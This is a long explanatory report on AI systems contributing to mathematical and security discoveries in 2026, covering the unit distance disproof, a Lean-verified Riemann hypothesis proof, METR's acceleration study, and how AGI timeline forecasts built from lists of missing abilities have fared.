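- A combination of known facts. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that some papers described fish oil as thinning the blood, while others described unusually thick blood in people with Raynaud's syndrome. Swanson suggested fish oil as a treatment, and a later trial supported the idea. The evidence for this kind of novelty is that both facts were in print, the connection was not, and the connection holds up when someone tests it.
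- A solution to a problem that someone else posed. The evidence is that the solution passes an independent check and that nobody had published one before. To judge the solver, one also needs to know what hints it had and how many similar problems it failed to solve.
- A worthwhile new problem. The evidence is that experts with no stake in the problem choose to work on it, and that their work leads to further results.
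- A concept that reorganises a field, such as negative numbers or probability. The evidence is that people use the concept to solve problems it was not designed for, which may take decades to become clear.

Masley argues that today's models can obviously create new knowledge, but finds it hard to imagine one inventing negative numbers if nothing in its training text hinted at them. On this view, models can combine existing concepts in a huge number of new ways but may be unable to form radically new ones, an ability that full human intelligence seems to require.

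### Erdős's unit distance conjecture

If *n* points lie on a flat surface, how many pairs of them can be exactly one unit apart? A row of points spaced one unit apart gives *n* − 1 pairs. A square grid with the same spacing gives about 2*n*, because each point has four neighbours and each pair involves two points.

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős found a better way to use the grid. Since 65 = 1² + 8² = 4² + 7², a grid point has 16 partners at a distance of √65. Shrinking the grid until √65 becomes one unit gives about 8*n* pairs. Using 1,105 (5 × 13 × 17) instead of 65 gives 32 partners and about 16*n* pairs. The number of pairs per point can therefore grow without limit, but only very slowly. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better, meaning that for any fixed δ above zero, the number of pairs would stay below *n*^(1+δ) once *n* was large enough.

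On 20 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its internal models had disproved this. The model constructed arrangements of *n* points, for arbitrarily large *n*, with at least *n*^(1+δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. The number theorist Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014. At that rate, *n* has to increase by a factor of about 3 × 10²¹ for the guaranteed number of pairs per point to double, so the result matters for theory rather than for practical use.

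OpenAI wanted to test whether a new general-purpose model could contribute to research, so it gave the model a collection of Erdős's problems, without singling out this one as promising. The model wrote the proof in one attempt without hints, and people then used OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, to improve the explanation. Outside mathematicians checked the proof by reading it, and nine of them published a shorter version with comments in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026).

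### How much of the disproof was new

Mathematicians can treat grid points as numbers of the form *a* + *bi*, where *a* and *b* are whole numbers and *i* is the square root of −1. Erdős kept this number system and used more and more primes, whereas the model's proof keeps a fixed set of primes and uses an endless sequence of larger number systems. Each of these systems forms a regular lattice in a space made up of many planes. The proof shows that the lattice contains many steps that have length 1 in every plane, so flattening it onto one plane keeps all those distances at 1.

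Most of the parts already existed. Number theorists had known for decades that suitable sequences of number systems exist, and others had used a similar counting argument for a different purpose. The new step was to let the number systems grow without limit in a problem about a flat plane. This combination of known ideas solved a problem someone else had posed.

Sawin explains why specialists could easily have missed it. The natural way to generalise Erdős's grid is to choose one other number system and take larger and larger regions of it. Every such system gives the same rate of growth that Erdős found, so the choice doesn't seem to matter. Another of the nine, Jacob Tsimerman, had tried to build a counterexample from varying number systems and thought of letting them grow, but found the calculations intimidating and made no progress.

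Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, adds that a person would have needed several unlikely things at once to succeed. They would have had to spend a long time on the problem, try seriously to disprove something Erdős believed, persist with other number systems, and know the relevant theory well. An article from the Mathematical Association of America likewise credits the model's success to doubting Erdős and persisting with known approaches.

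Melanie Matchett Wood believes that the experts behind the companion paper would have found a counterexample themselves if someone had brought them together a month earlier to look for one. But nobody had a particular reason to do so. If Wood is right, the model's advantage was that it searched where people had neglected to look, and a good team could have done the same reasoning.

Timothy Gowers suggests measuring a proof's difficulty by the shortest set of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. For this proof, the hints might be to look for a counterexample, to generalise the grid, and to use larger and larger number systems while keeping the primes small. Gowers guesses that the full set would be fairly short, and that Larry Guth and Nets Katz's 2010s proof of a related Erdős conjecture would need a much longer one. He at first misheard the news and thought the model had proved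 the conjecture, which would probably have required a major new idea, and he was relieved to learn that the result was a disproof. Even so, he bet that AI would soon solve problems that were harder to explain away.

Bloom gives a "moderated yes" when asking whether the disproof taught mathematicians anything about geometry. It showed that number theory has more to offer there than they suspected, but it introduced no powerful geometric tools. There are early signs that others find the idea useful. *The sum-product conjecture is false for real numbers* (2026), by Bloom, Sawin and two colleagues, appeared the same month and cites the companion paper. It refutes the conjecture that any set of numbers must have either many different sums or many different products. In July, *The Minkowski grid has robustly many repeated distances* (2026) cited both papers. If more such uses follow, the case for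 a new concept will get stronger, although people will have done much of the work of extracting that concept.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Six months later, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis made Gowers's bet look good. Alpöge chose this problem deliberately and had planned since student days to work on it. Anthropic had already reported in August that an employee who was not a mathematician had asked an internal version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis. It failed, but it raised a known lower bound in a related question from 41.6% to 67.2%, according to Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem*. Anthropic called this an unintended by-product of the request and did not expect the techniques to lead to a proof.

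The successful proof builds on an older one by Sergei Stepanov, which works for number systems built from polynomials. Stepanov's proof relies on multiplicity, the number of times a polynomial has the same root. For example, (*x* − 2)³ has the root 2 three times. Calculus can detect repeated roots, but whole numbers have no obvious equivalent. The new proof imitates multiplicity with a long chain of operations called theta lifts.

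Alpöge reports seeing how to combine two ideas in a simplified setting and then finding the corresponding setting for the real problem. Claude increasingly took the lead from there. Among other things, it suggested that the chain should be √*X* lifts long for a sum over the numbers up to *X*, or a thousand lifts for a million numbers. Other people's work also contributed. The timeline in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) begins with an OpenAI announcement on 6 October, in which Alpöge recognised a simplified form of Stepanov's method, and ends on 16 November.

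This account of the division of labour comes from Alpöge, who works for the company that makes Claude. But Alpöge admits to having little mastery of some of the mathematics in the proof, and to paraphrasing Claude's summary of the parts where Claude was the expert. The human contribution was therefore large at the start and small at the end, unlike in the unit distance problem, where people contributed only afterwards.

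### A proof that people can trust before they understand it

Alpöge published the proof only as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. This check will catch an invalid step, but it can't establish that the theorem means what people think it means. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) addresses both the validity of the steps and the meaning of the theorem. Mathlib, the shared library of mathematics written in Lean, already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted. Volunteers isolated that statement in a separate file, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly.

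Dozens of people then compiled the code, and several independent proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the result. The checkers worked on an inert copy, so hidden malicious code in the original could not interfere. All this took about a day. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, more than two hundred times shorter than the original. It passed the same kinds of checks, according to *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026).

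Understanding the proof is taking longer. Rubinstein used three AI systems to write a 265-page guide in the style of ordinary number theory. The guide reduces the hypothesis to 13 smaller claims, none of which it proves outright, and relies on the Lean code for the rest. The mathematician Terence Tao said in March that people prize problems like this partly because a solution should require a new type of mathematics or an unexpected connection. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof is still too long and rough for anyone to say whether its ideas will be useful elsewhere.

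The proof therefore conclusively shows that a person and a model together solved a problem that had been open since 1859. Whether it contains a concept that reorganises number theory will depend on what mathematicians do with it over the coming years.

From October to early December, OpenAI's and Anthropic's models also proved the local smoothing conjecture, which concerns how sharply waves can focus, and disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. They settled the invariant subspace problem and refuted several standard assumptions about how long certain computations must take. Williams reports that OpenAI released 706 significant results at once in October.

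### Looking for a change of slope

Famous results don't show whether people and machines together are discovering things faster, because AI might be replacing work that people would have done anyway. In August 2026 METR tried to find out by plotting discoveries of many kinds over time, whoever had made them, and looking for lines that became steeper around January 2026. Unlike evaluating AI companies' announcements, this method also captures discoveries by people who used AI without mentioning it.

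Reports of software vulnerabilities, flaws an attacker might exploit, rose sharply. OpenSSL is a library that encrypts internet traffic, and cURL is a tool for transferring data. The annual rates below assume reports continued at the same pace for the rest of 2026.

| Software | Flaws reported in 2025 | Flaws reported in 2026 | Annual rate compared with 2025 | Credited to AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
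| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 by 5 August | 11 times | 18, and perhaps 9 more |
| cURL | 9 | 36 by 24 June | 8 times | 15 |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August | 2.8 times | 37 |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | 2.5 times | 26 |

AI clearly accounts for much of the rise in the first two rows. *AI found 12 of 12 OpenSSL zero-days*, a vendor's account of its own system, describes people choosing which software to examine while the system finds the flaws, writes the fixes and tests them. Most of the increase in the last two rows has no AI label. Some of it may come from unlabelled AI use, and some from people searching harder because they fear attackers who use AI.

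Counting flaws also overstates their importance. Of the 15 cURL flaws credited to AI, 12 were low severity, compared with 10 of the other 21. In the first half of 2026, the number of vulnerabilities reported across all software rose 45% from the previous six months, while the number known to have been used in attacks rose only 10%. That gap may narrow, because attacks can come long after a flaw becomes public.

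METR found that mathematics had probably sped up somewhat. In 2026 AI helped solve three problems, including the Jacobian conjecture, from five well-known lists. People had been solving just under two problems a year from one of those lists, the mathematician Ben Green's 100 open problems. The number of new combinatorics papers on the main preprint server nearly doubled between January and July, though a new paper does not necessarily contain a discovery.

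Optimisation, meaning improvements to how efficiently computers do something, showed no clear change in any of seven series. The chess program Stockfish has gained about 50 rating points a year since 2013, including in 2026. In a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, AI made five of the improvements, a small part of the total.

The method has serious limits. AI agents collected and analysed all of the data, and METR warns that mistakes probably remain. Some lists record the date of a website update rather than the date of the solution. Others change too rarely to show a trend. The slope also stays the same if AI solves problems that people would otherwise have solved at the same rate.

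### Why some fields sped up and others did not

METR offers four possible reasons for the differences. People may have spent far more on searching for vulnerabilities. Models may be better at some kinds of problems. Companies may be keeping their discoveries secret, especially ones that make AI cheaper to train. Poor records can also hide a real acceleration.

The argument that secrecy could be hiding AI's contributions has become stronger since August, because Anthropic withheld much of the evidence behind METR's estimate that the company's progress had doubled in speed. If AI contributed to better training methods there, that would not appear in the public record.

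METR's view that the seven Millennium Prize problems were too few to reveal a trend now looks too cautious. Its reason was that mathematicians had solved only one since the list appeared in 2000. OpenAI solved a second in September, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, and the Riemann proof followed in November. Two solutions within three months, after one in 26 years, is an increase in the rate that is visible even with only seven problems.

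The later evidence on optimisation is less direct. One of the assumptions disproved in October was about 3SUM, the problem of finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero. The new method reduces the exponent in its running time from 2 to 1.9992. For a list of a million numbers, that saves about 1% of the steps, if the two methods are otherwise equally fast. The result is theoretically important, but a saving that small would not be noticeable in the practical programs that METR tracks.

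### Models that share knowledge and models that create it

METR suggests that a change in training may explain why models went from discovering almost nothing to discovering so much. *Knowledge-Creating LLMs* (Cunningham, 2026) distinguishes two types of model. A knowledge-sharing model learns from human judgement, such as people's ratings of its answers. It can bring an expert's knowledge to anyone who asks, but it rarely does better than the best experts. A knowledge-creating model learns from tasks with checkable results, so training can reward it for doing something no expert could have shown it. Cunningham regards these as two ends of a continuum.

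A knowledge-sharing model has little left to gain as it approaches everything that people know, but a knowledge-creating model can go beyond that limit. Bloom attributes AI's most surprising results to patience combined with familiarity with a vast range of techniques, so near-saturated knowledge contributes to discovery, though it was not enough by itself.

The two types also differ in how much they benefit from extra computation. Asking a chatbot once may be enough to learn what an expert would say, and asking a hundred times adds little. But a hundred times as much computation may let a model solve an open problem that it would otherwise fail to solve. Cunningham thinks it can be worth using billions of tokens on one problem if the solution is useful in many places.

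Cunningham also argues that many practical problems reduce to a small number of basic ones. A classic example is 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a set of simple logical conditions can all hold at once. A computer can translate many other problems into 3-SAT, such as scheduling exams without clashes, so a much better method for 3-SAT could help solve all of them. In October, AI systems found a method that takes less than the exponential time most experts had assumed 3-SAT needs. It is not yet known whether the method is fast enough for problems of practical size.

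The cost of a discovery is hard to estimate without knowing how many attempts failed. Willison (2026) reports that OpenAI used a version of Astra to solve ten problems on which nobody had made progress for at least a decade, spending less than $2,000 on each, but notes that OpenAI did not say how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. If the model attempted 500 problems to solve ten, the cost was up to $100,000 per solution. Wood similarly objects that the announcement of the unit distance result doesn't show how often AI has claimed a proof and been wrong.

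### Why cheap checking matters, and why it is not enough

Models have an advantage in fields where results are easy to check. Checking provides millions of reliable rewards during training and lets a model quickly discard bad ideas while it searches for a solution. It also lets people accept a result that they don't yet understand, as they did with the Riemann proof.

But easy checking can't fully explain METR's findings. Anyone can measure whether a chess program wins more games or a small model trains faster, yet these were the areas that showed no acceleration. This may be because many people already compete over such records, so few easy improvements are left. Daniel Litt, who helped check the unit distance proof, observes that the best autonomous AI mathematics has come from going through whole lists of problems and solving some of them. This gives the problems much more attention, which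 helps most with those that had received little. Easy checking and past neglect together may explain more than either alone, although OpenSSL is so widely used that its code was hardly neglected.

### Choosing what is worth doing

In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, Yates (2026) expects people to remember the proof as the moment they realised that AI had overtaken humans in mathematics. But solving problems is only part of mathematics. Gowers says it also includes building theories, formulating definitions and asking interesting questions, and guesses that AI will soon be good at those too.

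Erdős and Riemann posed the two famous problems of 2026, and people decided to give them to models. Alpöge used ideas from some of the mathematical results that people at OpenAI chose to pursue, and praises their taste in choosing them. OpenAI wrote that people choose the problems that matter and decide which questions to pursue next.

Models do poorly on the most direct test of research judgement. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to choose the better of two AI safety proposals in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans and 50% for guessing. With only 92 pairs, the margin of error is about plus or minus 10 points, so even the best model may have been little better than chance. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November, two newer models scored close to chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below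 it. Models improved enormously at mathematics over the same period, so skill at solving problems does not seem to produce this kind of judgement.

The test is limited because it covers one field and measures agreement with experts rather than whether a proposal leads to good research. Experts can share a mistake. Most believed Erdős's conjecture, and a model that had fully absorbed their judgement might never have looked for a counterexample. Arul Shankar, another of the nine mathematicians, notes that the model spent most of its recorded reasoning trying to construct one. That may reflect good intuition, or just a habit of attempting constructions.

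But a score near chance doesn't show that a model has better judgement than the experts either. If it did, it should disagree with them in a consistent way, and its choices should turn out well when people carry out the research. Nobody appears to have tested this. The test would take much longer than comparing labels, which is one reason judgement is harder to train than proof.

### Fields where checking is slow

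A model can succeed in mathematics with mediocre judgement because failed attempts take little time. Suppose it has 1,000 ideas, of which 10 are good. If a computer can check each idea in a minute, it will find all 10 in less than 17 hours. If each idea needs a six-month experiment and a laboratory can run five at a time, checking them all takes 100 years. The laboratory has to choose which ideas to test, so its progress depends on judgement.

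The scores on *TASTE* can be applied to a laboratory that can test only one proposal from each of 100 pairs, assuming that the experts' labels are right and that other fields are similar. The laboratory would pick the better proposal 50 times by tossing a coin, 60 times with the best model's advice and 77 times with a human expert's. The model would help a little, but replacing the expert with it would lead to worse choices.

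Mowshowitz reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, concludes from the Riemann proof that the same methods should make AI very good at anything that can definitely be tested, including making better AI. Williams considers the possibility that the intelligence behind the proof doesn't extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding. Both could be partly right, because a great deal of engineering can be tested this way, while results in much of medicine, business and politics are slow or ambiguous.

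Cunningham suggests that some of these fields may need fewer experiments than people expect. If a few underlying regularities determine a result, a model may be able to work them out from existing data, but if thousands of separate details determine it, researchers have to collect more data. Protein structure was partly the first kind of problem. DeepMind's AlphaFold learned from structures that laboratories had measured over decades, and could then predict many others without new measurements. Nobody knows in advance how many other fields are like this, and success in mathematics provides little evidence either way.

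Recent forecasts by informed people were wrong by decades even in mathematics, which has clear problems and exact checks, so we should be cautious about naming the fields that will hold out. Williams reports that a group of skilled forecasters gave a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2026, and that Tao had speculated about an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis around 2050.

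AI research lies between mathematics and medicine in how easily ideas can be tested. Many experiments give a numerical result within hours or weeks, so a model can learn from them much faster than from clinical trials. But large training runs are too expensive to do for every idea, so someone has to choose which ones to test this way. Weak research judgement would slow the automation of the field most at this step, and the proposals in *TASTE* came from a branch of AI research.

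## Whether a list of missing abilities can yield a date

Poor research judgement joins lasting memory and reliability on the list of things that today's models seem to lack. Getting a date for AGI from such a list takes four steps:

1. Choose a definition of AGI.
2. List the abilities that the definition requires and current models lack.
3. Estimate when each of these gaps will close.
4. Combine the estimates into one date.

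The last step looks like bookkeeping, but it can move the answer by more than a decade.

### Five gaps and one date

Suppose the list has five gaps: learning on the job, seeing reliably, recognising one's own ignorance, judging research ideas, and keeping a long project on course. A forecaster gives each a 50% chance of closing by 2030. If the gaps close independently, the chance that all five close by then is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. For an even chance of AGI by 2030, each gap would need a 0.5^(1/5), or about 87%, chance of closing.

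If one advance would close all five gaps, they close together or not at all, so a 50% chance for each gives a 50% chance for all five. Real gaps are probably only partly related. Learning on the job should improve research judgement, for example, but may do little for eyesight. With a correlation of 0.7 (0 means unrelated, 1 means they always close together), each gap would need about a 74% chance of closing for all five to have a 50% chance.

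The same problem appears when the estimates are in years. Suppose each gap has an even chance of closing within three years and, if it stays open, the same chance in each three-year period after that. The table shows how long it takes to reach an even chance that every gap has closed.

| How the gaps close | Five gaps | Six gaps |
|---|---|---|
| All together | 3 years | 3 years |
| Independently, over the same period | 8.8 years | 9.6 years |
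| One after another | 20 years | 25 years |

A forecaster who expects each gap to take about three years to close could therefore mean AGI in three years or in twenty. The total in the last row is more than 15 years, or five times three, because a gap can take far longer than three years but never less than zero.

The right-hand column matters because nobody can be sure that the list is complete. If five gaps close independently, each with an 87% chance, the overall chance is 50%. A forgotten sixth gap lowers that to 44% if it also has an 87% chance of closing, and to 25% if it has an even chance. The omission leaves the forecast unchanged only if whatever closes the other gaps also closes the sixth. If the list includes an ability that AGI turns out not to need, the forecast will be too late.

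### Why "halfway to AGI" is not a date

Estimating a date from GPT-5's score of 57 out of 100 on Hendrycks and colleagues' scale requires a rate of progress. The score rose by 30 points in the 29 months between the release of GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5 in August 2025. At that rate, the remaining 43 points would take another 42 months, and the score would reach 100 in early 2029.

Extrapolating the ten abilities separately gives a very different answer. Working memory, which rose from 2 points to 4, would reach 10 in late 2032. Memory storage, memory retrieval and speed, which account for 23 of the 43 missing points, did not rise, so they would never reach 10.

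Neither extrapolation is a serious forecast, because two models provide only one rate for each ability and a single breakthrough could change it. Khoja's forecast instead relied on separate judgements of how hard each gap would be to close.

### The "benchmarks and gaps" forecast

The best-known attempt to work through such a list is *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), published with *AI 2027* in April 2025. It predicted when a company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, 30 times as fast. The company must also be able to run 30 copies per human engineer on 5% of its computing power. A superhuman coder is much narrower than AGI, but Lifland and Jurkovic expected it to speed up AI progress substantially.

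The forecasters started from RE-Bench, METR's set of research engineering tasks, such as making training code run faster. On the five tasks they used, people had a median score of 0.66 after eight hours, and the best model scored about 0.6 when it could make many attempts and keep the best. They counted the benchmark as saturated at 1.5, roughly what they thought the best human would average. The curve they fitted to past scores reached 1.5 in 2026.

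Next they asked what a model with that score would still lack. They arranged the gaps as a series of milestones, each strictly harder than the one before, so they had to add up the times. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, made its own estimates. The table gives each median in months of progress at the pace of 2024.

| Gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that take people about a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
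| Large, complex code bases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working without tests or clear instructions | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects at once | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Lower cost and higher speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything not on the list | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

No row covers general factual knowledge. The closest is familiarity with an AI company's own projects, which all three expected models to pick up in less than three months.

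The largest disagreement is over working without feedback. FutureSearch pointed out that AI agents on RE-Bench had checked their score 25 to 37 times an hour, while human experts checked 3.4 times an hour. An agent that improves by constantly checking its score may do much worse without one. Lifland shared some of this worry. He had repeatedly seen models improve faster than expected on easily graded tasks but affect real work less than expected. His 80% range for the time needed to close this gap ran from less than a month to almost four years.

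A simulation drew a size for each gap from ranges like this one, with a correlation of 0.7 between the sizes. It then shortened the total time to allow for AI speeding up its own development. The median date for a superhuman coder was 2028 with Lifland's estimates, 2027 with Jurkovic's and 2032 with FutureSearch's.

All three then moved their overall forecasts later, to 2030, 2028 and 2033, to allow for factors outside the simulation. FutureSearch moved its forecast from January 2032 to November 2033 in *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027*, and explained that forecasting within a model makes it hard to consider every factor. The row for unlisted gaps was meant to cover such factors, so the forecasters evidently thought it was too small.

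### Criticism and replacement

The most detailed criticism came in June 2025 from a physicist who writes under the name titotal. *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models* (2025) points out that the simulation never used the fitted RE-Bench curve. It used the forecasters' own ranges for the saturation date, and Lifland's ran from September 2025 to January 2031.

The curve also depended on a guess by Lifland and Jurkovic that scores would level off at around 2.0. When titotal estimated the ceiling from the data instead, the curve levelled off near the scores that models already had, which would mean that no model would ever saturate RE-Bench. titotal did not believe this result either, but used it to show that no one can predict the ceiling of such a curve from its early part.

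The gaps were harder to criticise in detail because they were estimates about a technology that did not yet exist, and titotal objected that nobody could check them. titotal also drew six curves through METR's time horizons, each with a plausible argument behind it. The curves put the superhuman coder anywhere from less than a year away to never.

*Comments on AI 2027* argues against this from history: people are bad at guessing which abilities a job requires, so they discover more gaps once models have closed the first ones. One of the forecasters replied that with earlier benchmarks it had usually been clearer that solving them would fall far short of AGI, but accepted the warning and mentioned chess as a precedent for it.

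Lifland and Kokotajlo paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes and agreed that the RE-Bench step might be unnecessary. They rejected the low ceiling because reference solutions to the tasks already scored 1.0. They defended using judgement where data was missing and called their forecast the least bad one available.

They have a point, since leaving out a gap because nobody can measure it amounts to assuming that it will take no time to close. But the total is still an opinion, even though it is itemised, and the table shows that informed opinions differed by more than a factor of two. In December 2025 the forecasters added a notice that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment".

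They also reported a bug in the simulation, which was supposed to increase AI's contribution to research gradually. If the speed-up was 1.1 at the start and 8.5 at the end, it should have been 1.87 halfway through, but the code made it 3.06. This brought the median date forward by about nine months. Lifland had already moved the median from December 2028 to March 2030 in a revision that May, mainly because the original didn't account enough for research getting harder as the easy ideas run out.

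That December, the AI Futures Project replaced the method with its simulation based on METR's time horizons. The simulation predicted a superhuman coder three to five years later than the simpler of the two methods published with *AI 2027*, a method that also used time horizons. About two years of the five came from assuming that AI would speed up research less before coding was fully automated, and another year from recognising that researchers need computing power for experiments. The group said these changes to the model had affected its views more than new evidence about AI had. Its forecasts moved earlier again in 2026.

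A forecast that replaces the list with a single required time horizon still depends on guesswork about missing abilities. In April 2025 Lifland thought that a superhuman coder would need to handle real tasks that take people six months, but set the requirement on METR's tasks at ten years. Most of the difference was an allowance for features of real work that METR's tasks leave out, especially poor feedback. With a single figure, readers can no longer see how much each missing ability adds to the requirement.

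### How forecasts have fared

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, who wrote 80,000 Hours' guide to AGI timelines, checked predictions against 18 months of progress. He found that superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting geopolitical events) and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it less. Company leaders were usually a little too optimistic. Todd estimates that what they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months.

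Many of the predictions come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and others. The time horizons in the table come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), and the rest from Todd.

| Measure | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd: 32% by end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
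| LiveCodeBench Pro score (programming problems) | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | Experts: 3.4 hours by end of 2026; superforecasters: 3.5 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
| Combined annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |
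| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |
| Effect on GDP and employment | Most forecasters: not large by now | Not large |

The time horizon result came while LEAP was still collecting answers. The longest horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. Less than three weeks later, METR's measurement of Claude Mythos Preview already showed most of the growth that experts expected by the end of the year.

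The largest error was in mathematics. The 2054 estimate came from a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. A year later, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg et al., 2025) reported a median 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. Todd had given only a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

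Todd blames two mistakes for the forecasts that were too low. Todd assumed that progress, which had sped up in 2024, would slow partway back to the older trend, but it didn't. Todd also treated a rise from 10% to 12% on a benchmark as comparable to a rise from 2% to 4%. When scores grow by doubling, a rise from 2% to 4% is equivalent to one from 10% to 20%. A gap can therefore look large for years and then close quickly.

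The misses are not independent. Anyone who expected the faster trend to fade would have guessed too low on mathematics, programming and time horizons, so the six misses are closer to one mistake than to six separate ones. They are good evidence that forecasters should take recent trends more seriously, but weaker evidence about AGI dates, since Todd could not score any forecasts of those.

People can also mispredict benchmark scores and still be right about when AGI will arrive. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to expect faster benchmark gains. But the report explains that Lifland and Erdil differ mainly over how much benchmark scores reveal about human-level AI. Someone with Erdil's view can accept that scores rose faster than expected and barely change their AGI forecast.

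*AI 2027* did well in Todd's comparison and even underestimated revenue, although the forecast behind it had a bug and a list of unverifiable gaps. This suggests the forecasters have good judgement about near-term trends, but it doesn't show that adding up the gaps works, because the sum was meant to predict when a superhuman coder would arrive and none has arrived.

### When a gap closes and the expected result does not follow

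Deep Blue's victory at chess is the classic case of a machine mastering one ability without reaching general intelligence. More recently, GPT-5 earned full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing on the AGI score, yet a year later much stronger models still could not meet Epoch AI's standard for an employee. Lifland had a similar experience with easily graded tasks.

*35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5*, an August 2025 essay from Second Thoughts, compares this to film shows at computer graphics conferences. Each year's images looked real until the next year's showed what had been missing, such as hair that moved naturally. As an example from AI, the essay cites a statement by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, at the launch of GPT-5 that AGI would arrive once AI could learn continuously. The writer had never heard Altman name that gap before.

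The essay also suggests that models' enormous knowledge may hide weak fluid intelligence. If so, closing the knowledge gap made it harder to see which other abilities belonged on the list.

Kokotajlo draws the opposite lesson from much the same history. In December 2025 he described the previous ten years as a series of supposed limitations being overcome, and he expected models to overcome most of the remaining ones too. Both descriptions are accurate, because people keep finding new gaps as models close the ones already named. The dispute is over how many gaps remain, and past successes can't settle that.

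Models may already have an ability even if its expected effects haven't appeared, because people may be slow to use it. Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* reports that two groups with very different timelines agree that benchmark scores overstate practical usefulness, but disagree about how much. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist in the more sceptical group, argues in AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* that reorganising work around a new technology takes decades and has hardly begun even in software engineering.

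Of these two explanations, slow adoption delays AGI if the definition requires machines to have taken over most jobs, but not if it only requires that they could. The small effect on GDP so far is compatible with either explanation.

A result can also arrive while a supposedly necessary ability is still missing. Wyeth blamed the lack of discoveries partly on poor learning and retention, but models solved famous problems in 2026 without any public evidence that they had acquired lasting memory of their work. Kokotajlo thinks the same could happen in AI research, with frequent retraining and very large files of notes making up for the lack of continual learning. Because a list may include unnecessary abilities as well as omit necessary ones, a forecast based on it can be too late or too early, so the list can't provide even a reliable earliest date.

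### How much the definition changes the answer

In a 2023 survey that the AI Futures Project cites, AI academics gave a median of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every possible task without help, but 2116 for machines that can take over every occupation completely. The first achievement should make the second possible, so much of the 69-year difference seems to come from the wording of the questions. Answers also changed considerably when the survey asked how likely a milestone was by a given year instead of asking for the year in which it would reach a given probability.

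The LEAP panel used a more precise definition in spring 2026. A commercially available system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job, and cost no more than five times as much as human labour. More than half of the panel must also agree that such a system exists.

The median expert gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100. Assuming it does, experts gave a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters put the 50% date at 2047. Including the 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century lowers the experts' chance by 2050 to about 40% and moves their 50% date to around 2057. These adjusted figures are approximate because they multiply the median answers to two questions, which may come from different people.

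The panel also gave its AGI date before most of the year's mathematical discoveries. The survey closed on 11 May, nine days before OpenAI announced the unit distance result. The panel's nearer forecasts already look slow. The median expert expected an 80% time horizon of eight hours by 2030. That horizon was 3.1 hours in May 2026. If it doubled every seven months, it would reach eight hours in early 2027, and it would get there sooner on the faster recent trend.

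The institute's summary of the wave gives the panel's numbers but not the reasons for them. Stored knowledge is unlikely to determine whether a system meets the definition, however, because the definition requires better performance at work, at a limited cost. Experts also disagree a great deal. Murphy and colleagues found that about half of the variation in LEAP's forecasts came from differences between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

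Forecasters can extrapolate a trend instead of listing gaps, but they then have to choose which trend. Leading AI companies had revenue of about $20 billion a year in late 2025, growing 4.1-fold annually. The AI Futures Project calculated that at that rate, their revenue would reach $100 trillion, most of the world economy, around the end of 2031. Revenue growth has slowed in every earlier technology industry, so the group gave this method only some weight.

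Forecasting from time horizons requires a similar choice. With Kokotajlo's December 2025 estimates, automated coding would arrive in 2029 if each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last, and in 2034 if all doublings are equally hard.

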